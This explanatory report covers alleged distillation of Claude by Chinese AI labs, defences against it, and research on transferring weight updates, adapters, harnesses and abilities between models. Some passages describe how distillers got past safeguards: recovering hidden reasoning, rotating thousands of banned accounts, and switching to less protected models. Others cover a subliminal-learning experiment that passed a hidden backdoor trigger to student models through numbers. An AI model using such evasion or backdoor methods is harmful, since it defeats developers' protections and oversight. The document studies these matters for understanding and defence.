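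| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

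Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's replies, and kept exchanges for training. It also says that SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company.

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made their own accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), they said the companies had systematically mined American models since 2024, including Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model, saying it left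 out the cost of data from illicit distillation. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as groundless and called on Washington to stop making them, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

Anthropic has the server logs, so it is well placed to count exchanges, but outsiders cannot check its attributions. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns as a reason to keep US limits on chip exports to China, which it supports.

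### How much ability the exchanges bought

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the student improved, because many of them were never examples for a student to imitate. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges over ten days to clean up text it had already collected, and that Xiaomi had Claude judge answers and reconstruct programming environments. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges it relayed, but Anthropic does not say how many. Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own AI research, which could speed up its work without any distillation.

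DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, so the 12.1 million exchanges from July cannot have contributed to it. In February, Anthropic had attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Alibaba announced Qwen 3.5 in February, so the exchanges counted from May to July could have affected only later versions of it.

Anthropic nevertheless wrote in February that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that distillation in its own research produced large improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but the report gives no scores for these experiments. Anthropic also wrote that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either,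 because better reasoning helps with almost everything. Similarly, Kaunismaa and colleagues, a group that included Anthropic researchers, found in a 2026 ICLR paper that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers can increase the open model's ability to do harmful tasks.

The AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Beren Millidge have argued that the effect of distillation on Chinese models is oversold. One reason for caution is that the companies behind these models train their own base models, which provide most of the knowledge a student model builds on. Another is that they have other teacher models. Li, Jiang and colleagues list DeepSeek and Xiaomi among the developers that combine several specialist models into one by on-policy distillation. This method needs the teachers' probabilities, so the teachers are normally the company's own models.

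But the effect of a small number of exchanges is not necessarily small. Tang and Yang improved a model's mathematics with only 799 prompts, though the student model was small and they could see the teacher's probabilities. A few hundred thousand good solutions to hard programming tasks might help a large model noticeably more than millions of routine conversations, which might add almost nothing.

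Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the exchanges, and comparing both versions with Claude. Only the accused companies could do this. The controlled experiments make it likely that some ability moved, especially in coding and reasoning, but they don't show how much.

The cost is easier to estimate. Exame lists Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 151 million answers would cost about $7.6 million if each were 1,000 tokens long, and about $76 million if each were 10,000. Alibaba allegedly used Anthropic's Opus models, whose price may differ, and Anthropic says many accounts behind such campaigns use stolen cards or keys. The estimate also excludes the cost of training the student model. The higher figure is close to the reported cost of training GPT-4, so distillation on this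 scale is not necessarily cheap at full price.

### Defences

Developers can try to hide the part of a model's output that is most useful for copying it. A student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer, so Anthropic now provides only a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the full version. Anthropic says this makes the transcripts less useful for training, but that Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover the full reasoning. With a later model, Fable 5.1, the company stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. These measures also affect honest customers, who see less of how Claude reached an answer and may need to change software that edits its own conversation history.

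Hiding a model's reasoning cannot protect abilities that are visible in its answers. For example, a student model can learn to program from finished programs without seeing the reasoning behind them. Someone can also use a different model to write out the missing steps, though these may be worse than the originals.

Providers can detect distillation from customers' behavior instead of from the text. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models that flag suspicious traffic, and looks for accounts that share payment methods or timing. It can then ban a whole network or require proof of identity. Resellers make detection harder by mixing distillation with ordinary traffic and replacing accounts as they lose them. When Anthropic banned a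 group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group, according to the company's September report. Detection is also harder when a company buys old conversations from a vendor, because the people who had them may have been ordinary users.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives the best available measure of these defences. It reports early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. If that applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. The higher number is almost as many as the February report attributed to all three companies together, and the lower one is ten times what it attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic can only count the collection it detects. A company that loses 90% of its data may also keep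 the most valuable 10%, so the loss of ability could be much smaller than the loss of data.

A third approach is to alter the output so that a student model learns less from it. In February, Anthropic said it was developing changes to its models and API that would do this without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. This is hard because customers read the same text a student would train on. A wrong step inserted to mislead the student could also mislead the customer. In theory, no scheme can copy-protect a function that people can learn from its inputs and outputs, so developers can only hope to make the learning slower and more expensive.

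Anthropic has gone further with people who use Claude to develop competing models, announcing that it would make Fable 5 less effective for this work by changing the prompt, the model's internal signals or a small set of added weights (quoted in Willison, 2026). It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Users cannot see these limits, unlike Anthropic's measures against distillation. If the system misclassifies a researcher, they could get worse answers and blame the model or the experiment.

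Any of these defences may also lead the distiller to switch to another developer's model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

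## Can a skill be moved without moving the whole model?

Distillation usually takes many examples. It would take less work to move only the part of the system that holds the skill, such as the weight changes from fine-tuning, or the instructions and tools in the harness.

Changes to weights usually work only in models closely related to the one they came from. Instructions and tools move more easily, though a weak model may not use them well.

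### Adapters and task vectors

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them a little, so the tuned model takes up as much space as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W alone and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. The software then adds their product to W:

W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. Matrix A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and matrix B 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together, A and B hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Engineers call such a pair an adapter. One copy of a model can do many jobs by switching adapters, and many people publish the ones they make.

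A task vector is the equivalent for a model that someone has fine-tuned in the ordinary way:

task vector = tuned weights − base weights

A toy model has two units. Each unit multiplies the input by its own weight and squares the result, and the model adds the two squares. The base weights are (1.0, 2.0), so an input of 1 gives 1² + 2² = 5. Fine-tuning changes the weights to (1.3, 1.8), which lowers the output to 4.93. The task vector is the change in weights, (0.3, −0.2).

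Suppose the developer releases a slightly updated base model with weights (1.1, 2.1). Adding the vector gives (1.4, 1.9) and lowers the output from 5.62 to 5.57, a drop close to the original effect.

Another model, with weights (2.0, 1.0), computes the same function as the first base model because the order of the units doesn't affect the sum. But adding the vector gives (2.3, 0.8), which raises the output to 5.93 instead of lowering it to 4.93, because the increase meant for the small weight went to the large one. The right vector for this model is (−0.2, 0.3), the same numbers in the opposite order.

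Real networks have thousands of units in each layer. Training starts from random weights, so chance largely determines which unit performs which function. Two separately trained models can perform equally well yet have no unit-by-unit correspondence. For this reason, as *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes, work with task vectors usually assumes that all the models started from the same weights.

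### Moving an update to another version

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) used two versions of Meta's Llama, 3.0 and 3.1, each with 8 billion weights. Meta released each version both as a base model and as an "Instruct" model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers subtracted the weights of the 3.1 base model from those of 3.1 Instruct and added the difference to the older 3.0 base model, with no further training.

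| Test | Llama 3.0 base | With 3.1's fine-tuning added | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 88% |
| Competition mathematics | 17.3 | 44.7 | 50.3 | 83% |
| Following instructions | 34.5 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 92% |
| Graduate-level science | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 40% |

Meta's own fine-tuning of the older model had scored only 28.8 in competition mathematics, so the transferred update worked much better than the one made for that model. The transfer took one subtraction and one addition per weight. The method requires both the base and the tuned weights, so it is limited to open-weight models and to developers working with their own models.

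The same method can save small language communities from repeating their work whenever a new model comes out. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 16,700 Turkish examples, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8 to 43.2. Adding the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised the newer model's score from 27.7 to 43.2. The method didn't help with Sinhala, because the newer model was already better than the fine-tuned older one.

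Fine-tuning changes do not always transfer well between models with a common ancestor. Lin and colleagues also took five snapshots from the training of a single model, OLMo 2 7B. Three came from a first stage of training on general web text, and two from a second stage with better text and more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned every snapshot on the same mathematics problems, then applied the resulting changes to the other snapshots. The final snapshot scored 65.5% on school mathematics without any of these changes. With the change from the snapshot just before it, the score rose to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning it directly (75.5%). With the change from the earliest snapshot, the score fell to 19.6%.

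They conclude that addition works best when the two models are linearly connected, meaning weights partway between them also make a good model. Even the collapsed model was a usable starting point, since ordinary fine-tuning brought it to 78.6%, higher than the same snapshot reached without the borrowed change.

### Models with no common ancestor

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of moving a task vector between two image models. The models had the same architecture but were trained separately on different data. The table gives the average accuracy on eight tasks, such as reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs.

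| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New model before the move | 62.2% |
| Plain addition | 54.2% |
| Reordering the units first | 63.7% |
| Dropping parts of the vector that conflict with the new model | 70.8% |
| Rotating the vector to fit the new model | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning the new model directly | 92.9% |

Plain addition hurt performance, as in the toy example. Reordering the units, as *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) does, would fix the toy example completely but gained only 1.5 points here. A likely reason is that separately trained models differ in more than the order of their units. A feature that one model represents with a single unit may be spread over many units in the other.

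Son and colleagues' own method can handle this, because a rotation can mix units as well as swap them. They run the same few images through both models and record two things at each layer: the numbers coming in, and how a change in the numbers going out would affect the error. They then find the rotation that best matches the first model's incoming numbers to the second's, and another for the outgoing side. The moved vector is

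new vector = R_outᵀ × old vector × R_in

where R_in and R_out are the two rotations, and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. With five images per category, this achieved 58% of the gain from direct fine-tuning. It also worked between models of different sizes. When the new model had wider layers, the retained gain was 54%, and when it also had more layers, it was about half.

Adapters have the same problem. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, explain that an adapter's A matrix reads the numbers that a layer receives from earlier layers. In another model, those numbers are different, so the adapter makes the wrong correction. They ran the same text through Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a relative with further training to handle images, and estimated a matrix T that converts the second model's numbers into approximately those of the first. Replacing A with ATᵀ builds this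 conversion into the adapter. T depends only on the two models, so the same T works for every adapter moved between them.

Dinh and colleagues use the converted adapter as a starting point for training on a new task, and don't expect it to work well on its own. On most of the tasks they tried, this gave better results than starting from random numbers. *LoRA-X* (2025) moves adapters between image generators without any training, mainly within one family of models, and describes moves between families as a challenge. *Cross-LoRA* (2025), however, reports strong transfer between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families without data or training.

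If the training data is still available, fine-tuning the new model directly will usually work better than moving the update, as the 13-point gap between 80.0% and 92.9% suggests. Moving the update is more useful when the data is private or lost, or when there are too many adapters to retrain.

### Subliminal learning

Shared ancestry can also let a trait pass between models through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared with several OpenAI models and with Qwen2.5-7B, but not when the teacher and student came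 from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues' theory of why this happens is similar to the logic of task vectors. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change to its weights. If the student starts from the same base, training it to match any of the teacher's outputs, even just numbers, tends to move its weights in the direction of that change. If the student's weights are unrelated to the teacher's, training on the same numbers moves them in a different direction.

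A skill can also pass from one model to another through training data unrelated to that skill. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, fine-tuned a teacher model to count letters in a text, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, after filtering out anything about spelling or counting letters. The copy's accuracy rose to 59.8%, which is 48% of the teacher's gain. Training Nemotron, a model from another family, on one of these sets of answers barely changed its accuracy, which went from 9.8% to 9.5%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

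An entirely new skill was harder to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. A student model learned part of this skill from unrelated text, but only when its training included the teacher's probabilities for each token. When trained on the text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values.

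Other researchers have tested whether the two models really need a common origin:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo, Qwen named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.
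- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models that let them vary one thing at a time. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median rise in its probability was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

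These results contradict the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that the models must share their starting weights. Sharing them makes the effect much stronger, at least when the student learns only from text, but doesn't guarantee it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that Llama 3 students barely changed, although the researchers could approximately recover the teacher's secret instruction from the data.

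Ancestry mattered less in on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The signal is easier to explain here because the teacher gives animal names a higher probability even where the text never mentions an animal. In a related experiment, hiding those probabilities from the student greatly reduced the effect.

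A rival that trains its own base model on another company's text will therefore probably gain little in this hidden way, and will learn mostly from what the text shows. A developer that trains one of its models on outputs from another of its own models has more reason to worry. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher model a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Student models trained only on numbers the teacher generated followed the rule 23.5% of the time, and never answered in French otherwise. Nobody could have found the rule by reading the numbers. However, the conditions were somewhat artificial, and real training data is far more varied.

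### Moving the harness

A harness doesn't depend on the order of a model's units, because it communicates with the model through text, but it can still greatly affect what the model can do. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, so the standard result alone would have understated what the model could do.

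*MOOSEnger* shows how much one harness can do for two different models. The harness helps engineers use MOOSE, a program from Idaho National Laboratory that simulates physical systems such as nuclear reactors. MOOSE reads input files in a strict format, and one wrong name can stop a simulation from running. The harness finds relevant documentation and examples, checks the model's draft, runs it, and returns any errors for the model to fix.

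The developers tested the harness on 200 requests. Without it, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 produced a file that ran in 5% of cases, and Google's smaller open-weight Gemma 4 31B never did. With it, GPT 5.2 succeeded in 89.5% of cases and Gemma in 76.5%, so the weaker model with the harness did far better than the stronger one without it. An organisation that can't send its designs to an outside company could run Gemma with the harness on its own computers, with a success rate only 13 percentage points below GPT 5.2's.

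The comparison favours the harness because the models working alone had one attempt and no error messages. A file that runs can also simulate the wrong thing. Gemma in the harness produced simulations that ran and were accurate for eight of ten further problems with known solutions. This harness moves easily to another model, but much of it is specific to MOOSE. The harness's developers keep those parts in a separate plugin, so adapting it to other simulation software would require a new plugin but not a new harness.

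Skill files are among the most portable parts of a harness. They are written guides to one kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. The bank's coding assistant might have one that lists the steps for tracing a failed payment. Copying the file takes almost no effort, and any language model can read it, but models differ in how well they follow it.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) comes close to testing this. It ran three of Meta's Llama models through 10,000 turns of conversation in healthcare and finance, full of traps such as requests to break a rule or misuse a tool. In half the turns, the models had vague instructions and poorly described tools. In the other half, they had clear instructions, well-described tools, reference material and guardrails. The table gives the share of turns with a defect.

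| Model | Weak context | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.0% | 0.8% |

The fuller context eliminated about 99% of the 70B model's defects but only 47% of the 8B model's. Bousetouane concludes that good instructions can't make a model safe to use if its ability is below a minimum level. A team that writes its guide for a strong model and then switches to a very small one to save money could therefore lose much of the benefit.

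The percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the traps were meant to cause failures. Bousetouane also works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software set the traps and scored the answers. The models are now old, and a current one might need less help. The study also changed the instructions, tools and guardrails together, so it can't show how much a skill file would achieve by itself.

### What common formats make portable

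Instructions are plain text, but tools need a connection to the harness. Without a common format, somebody has to write a separate connector for every combination of harness and tool. Five harnesses and 20 tools would need 100 connectors. With a common format, each harness and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 25.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is such a format. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools and describes what each is called, what it does and what inputs it takes. The harness passes these descriptions to the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness sends the request to the server and returns the result. *MOOSEnger* can use MCP to run simulations on a remote machine instead of on the engineer's own computer.

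If the bank put its fault records behind an MCP server, it could replace the assistant's model or harness without rebuilding the connection. A rival that copied the server's code would still not have the records or the passwords.

MCP can't make a model good at choosing tools either. Given only a short description, one model may search the fault records before changing any code, while another needs explicit instructions to do so. MCP also wouldn't have prevented the vLLM errors that spoiled most of Kimi K2's tool calls.

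### Moving an agent that has a history

Some agents work for the same person or company for months and build up notes, unfinished tasks and scheduled jobs, which their users may want to keep when switching to a better model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) proposes treating such an agent as three things that must survive a move: its identity (its name, values and relationships), its memory, and its "body", meaning its own code, instructions and tools. The model, harness, computer and chat app are replaceable.

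Their procedure for a move has six steps:

1. Stop the old copy from taking new work, and record that it is no longer in charge.
2. Save the agent's identity, memory, code version and unfinished tasks.
3. Check that the saved files are complete and that the new setting has what the agent needs.
4. Connect the new model, harness and accounts.
5. Load the saved files and start new sessions.
6. Test the agent, put the new copy in charge and resume its tasks.

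Much of this is meant to prevent two copies from acting at once. If someone just copied the files to a second computer, both copies would have the same memories and list of unpaid invoices, and both might pay them. Zhao and Zhao give each period of control a number that goes up at every handover, and their software rejects work from a copy with an old number. Outside services such as Slack don't check this number, so an outdated copy with working passwords could still do damage.

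The new setting may also allow more or less than the old one. If a tool is missing, Zhao and Zhao want the agent to report this and stop instead of quietly using a substitute. If the new computer gives the agent access to more files or accounts, someone should have to approve that access before the agent uses it.

One test of the approach used an agent that was already in use. It moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed both the model and the harness, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory, code and 22 task records survived. In a separate supervised test, agents began a task in Codex, continued it in another system called Muse and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt.

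The tasks in that test were simple arithmetic with no tools, and a person helped pass messages to Muse. Zhao and Zhao also don't claim that an agent behaves the same after a move. If the bank moved its coding assistant to a cheaper model in this way, the assistant would keep its notes and half-finished repairs, but it might be worse at finishing the repairs.

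## Do abilities carry over to new tasks, fields and machines?

If the bank's coding assistant started reviewing contracts, its success would depend mostly on what researchers call transfer, which is how much of what the model learned for coding is also useful for reviewing contracts.

### Positive, zero and negative transfer

Transfer is the change in a model's score on one task that results from training it on a different task:

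transfer = score on the new task after training on the old one − score on the new task before

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of programming problems, and a developer then trains it only on mathematics. The transfer is positive if the model now solves 40% of the programming problems, zero if it still solves 30%, and negative if it solves 20%. Negative transfer is usually an accident, though some of the defences known as binding are designed to cause it.

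An ability carries over from one task to another when the same steps help with both. For example, tracing a payment through a program and tracing an obligation through a contract both involve following references and keeping track of exceptions. But practice with payment software doesn't teach a model which contract terms a court will enforce.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give a mathematical account of how shared structure can help or hurt. They treat solving a problem as two steps: choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Training on an old problem changes how often the model chooses each strategy, and the change carries over to a new problem as follows:

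new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × (change factor)^c

The change factor is the number by which training multiplied the strategy's probability on the old problem. The exponent c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that on both problems a model looks for a formula 20% of the time and checks every case the other 80%. Training on the old problem raises the formula's share there to 60%. If c is 0, nothing changes on the new problem. If c is 0.5, the formula's share on the new problem rises from 20% to about 38%. This transfer is positive if the new problem has a formula and negative if it can only be solved by checking every case. Similarity therefore determines how much a habit carries over to the new problem, but not whether it helps there.

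Cheng and colleagues checked whether training changes strategies this way by comparing a model's answers to 240 questions before and after training on mathematics, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, though it might have appeared in a larger sample. The theory is much simpler than a real model, since it assumes training does not change how the model represents a problem.

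### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Mathematics is a popular subject for training because a computer can check the answers. Developers use it in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

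Huan, Li and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Test | RL, Huan and colleagues | RL, Cheng and colleagues | Imitation, Huan and colleagues | Imitation, Cheng and colleagues |
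|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +42.7 | +18.8 | +39.0 | +48.7 |
| Programming | +10.9 | +5.9 | −7.8 | −10.6 |
| Graduate-level science | +15.1 | +4.9 | +13.3 | +13.7 |
| Following instructions | +0.8 | −6.6 | −26.9 | −44.2 |
| Recognising invented answers | +5.0 | −6.7 | −33.4 | −35.8 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning (RL) both improved performance in science, but only RL improved programming, and imitation seriously damaged simpler skills. Huan and colleagues also found that, among more than 20 published reasoning models, those trained with RL consistently transferred their skills better. A likely reason is that RL trains a model on text it already tends to write, so it changes the model less. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, RL reinforces every strategy that reaches a right answer, while imitation reinforces only the strategies in the examples.

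The newer results are less encouraging about RL. After RL training, the model followed instructions less well, and its score on a test of using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. Cheng and colleagues' model also learned less mathematics than the other model, so side effects were not the only difference between the two training runs.

Transfer also depends on the model. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, went through the same RL training on mathematics and gained 9.3 points on the tool test on which Qwen lost 8.2. Its score barely changed on one programming test and fell 3.4 points on another. The choice of training problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen scored 46.2% in competition mathematics, compared with 33.1% without them. But its ability to follow instructions fell a little further.

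Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. The untrained Qwen model scored 10.7% on a planning test in Huan and colleagues' experiment, but 54.3% on the same test when Cheng and colleagues ran it. Such a large gap for the same model suggests that much of the difference came from how the questions were asked or marked. Huan and colleagues' RL model scored 65.4%, which is a gain of 54.7 percentage points over the first score but 11.1 over the second.

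This affects their summary measure, the transferability index, which divides the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics. The RL model's index for other kinds of reasoning is about 80%, but without the planning test it would be about 15%. Losses can also be misleading. After imitation training, Qwen's score on one set of science questions fell from 42.2% to 0, although it improved on a harder science test. The easier test limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so a model that had learned to write very long solutions may have reached the limit before finishing.

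Abilities seem to transfer best between subjects that have much in common. *PILOT* (2026) reports that a method for improving a model's planning transferred from mathematics to programming, and slightly less well in the other direction. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, training on mathematics, code or science improves performance in the other two, while training on abstract logic puzzles helps very little with other subjects. The survey attributes this to models' original training text, which contains far more mathematics, code and science. If so, some apparent transfer is the recovery of abilities the model already had.

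Training can also make a model more reliable but less versatile. Cheng and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts at each problem. In most cases, especially in mathematics, the trained model was more likely than the original to be right on a single attempt but solved fewer of the problems at least once. However, on one type of puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Success over many attempts matters to anyone who can make many attempts and check the answers automatically, such as a programmer with a good test suite.

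### One general ability or several?

If every ability transferred to every other, a model that was good at one thing would be good at everything. Researchers look for signs of this by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests. The usual method is factor analysis, which in its simplest form assumes that

score on a test = weight of the test × general ability + a part specific to that test

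and then calculates how much of the variation among models the general part can explain.

A single factor explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that the main factor accounted for 75% of the total variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%.

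Researchers disagree about how many further abilities there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three, the largest explaining only 33% of the shared variation. Zhu notes that another team found eight, and that the number depends partly on the rule for when to stop counting. Some pairs of tests are also almost unrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04.

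Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or work with tools. They did not form a separate factor, which suggests that they measure much the same thing as academic tests. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. With the best prediction methods, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. The improvement is small, but it means a single number leaves out some useful information. Other methods did better with one factor.

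None of this is direct evidence of transfer. If a developer trains each new model on more mathematics, law and programming, its newer models will beat its older ones in all three subjects even if nothing learned in one helps with another, and factor analysis will find a strong general ability. Zhu found that the main factor closely follows models' release dates. Removing the effect of dates lowered its share by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%, so dates are not the whole explanation. But developers also differ in how much they spend on improving all abilities at once, which could also produce a general factor without transfer. The general factor helps predict how a model will do on a test it has not taken, but only controlled training experiments like those with Qwen can show whether one ability causes another.

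### Harmful uses of ordinary abilities

A technology is dual-use if it can both help and harm people. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an example. A drug-discovery model proposed new molecules and scored them, normally with a penalty for those that looked toxic. As an exercise for a security conference, the researchers reversed this penalty. Within hours, the software had produced thousands of candidates that it rated as highly toxic.

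Transfer was nearly perfect because the two purposes need the same knowledge. A model that can identify dangerous molecules can be used either to avoid them or to look for them, and changing the purpose took almost no work. But the researchers made none of the predicted molecules, and producing a dangerous substance takes materials and practical skills that the model did not provide.

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a harder case. Hacking a program involves finding a flaw and then writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested exploit writing on known flaws in the Firefox browser. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while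 Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company did not explicitly train the model for this. They say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This is plausible because both jobs involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it fails and running it to check.

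This explanation is compatible with the sudden jump, because general improvement can have sudden effects on long tasks. If an exploit takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete about 1% of exploits. If the rate per step rises to 97%, it will complete about 54%. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute fit this pattern. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

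beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects instead that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks with RL. The argument is that hacking suits RL unusually well, since there is plenty of software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. Mythos also improved much more at hacking than at most other things, which is what targeted training usually produces. beren has no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative. Anthropic knows how it trained the model, and its statement contradicts the theory. The statement does leave some room for interpretation, because a model can practise related security tasks without its developer intending to teach it to write exploits.

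Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines how much Mythos Preview's hacking ability jumped, but not why. From about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploits, it estimates that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Organisations reported far more serious flaws after the model's release, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, so more searching could explain much of the increase. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI says earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

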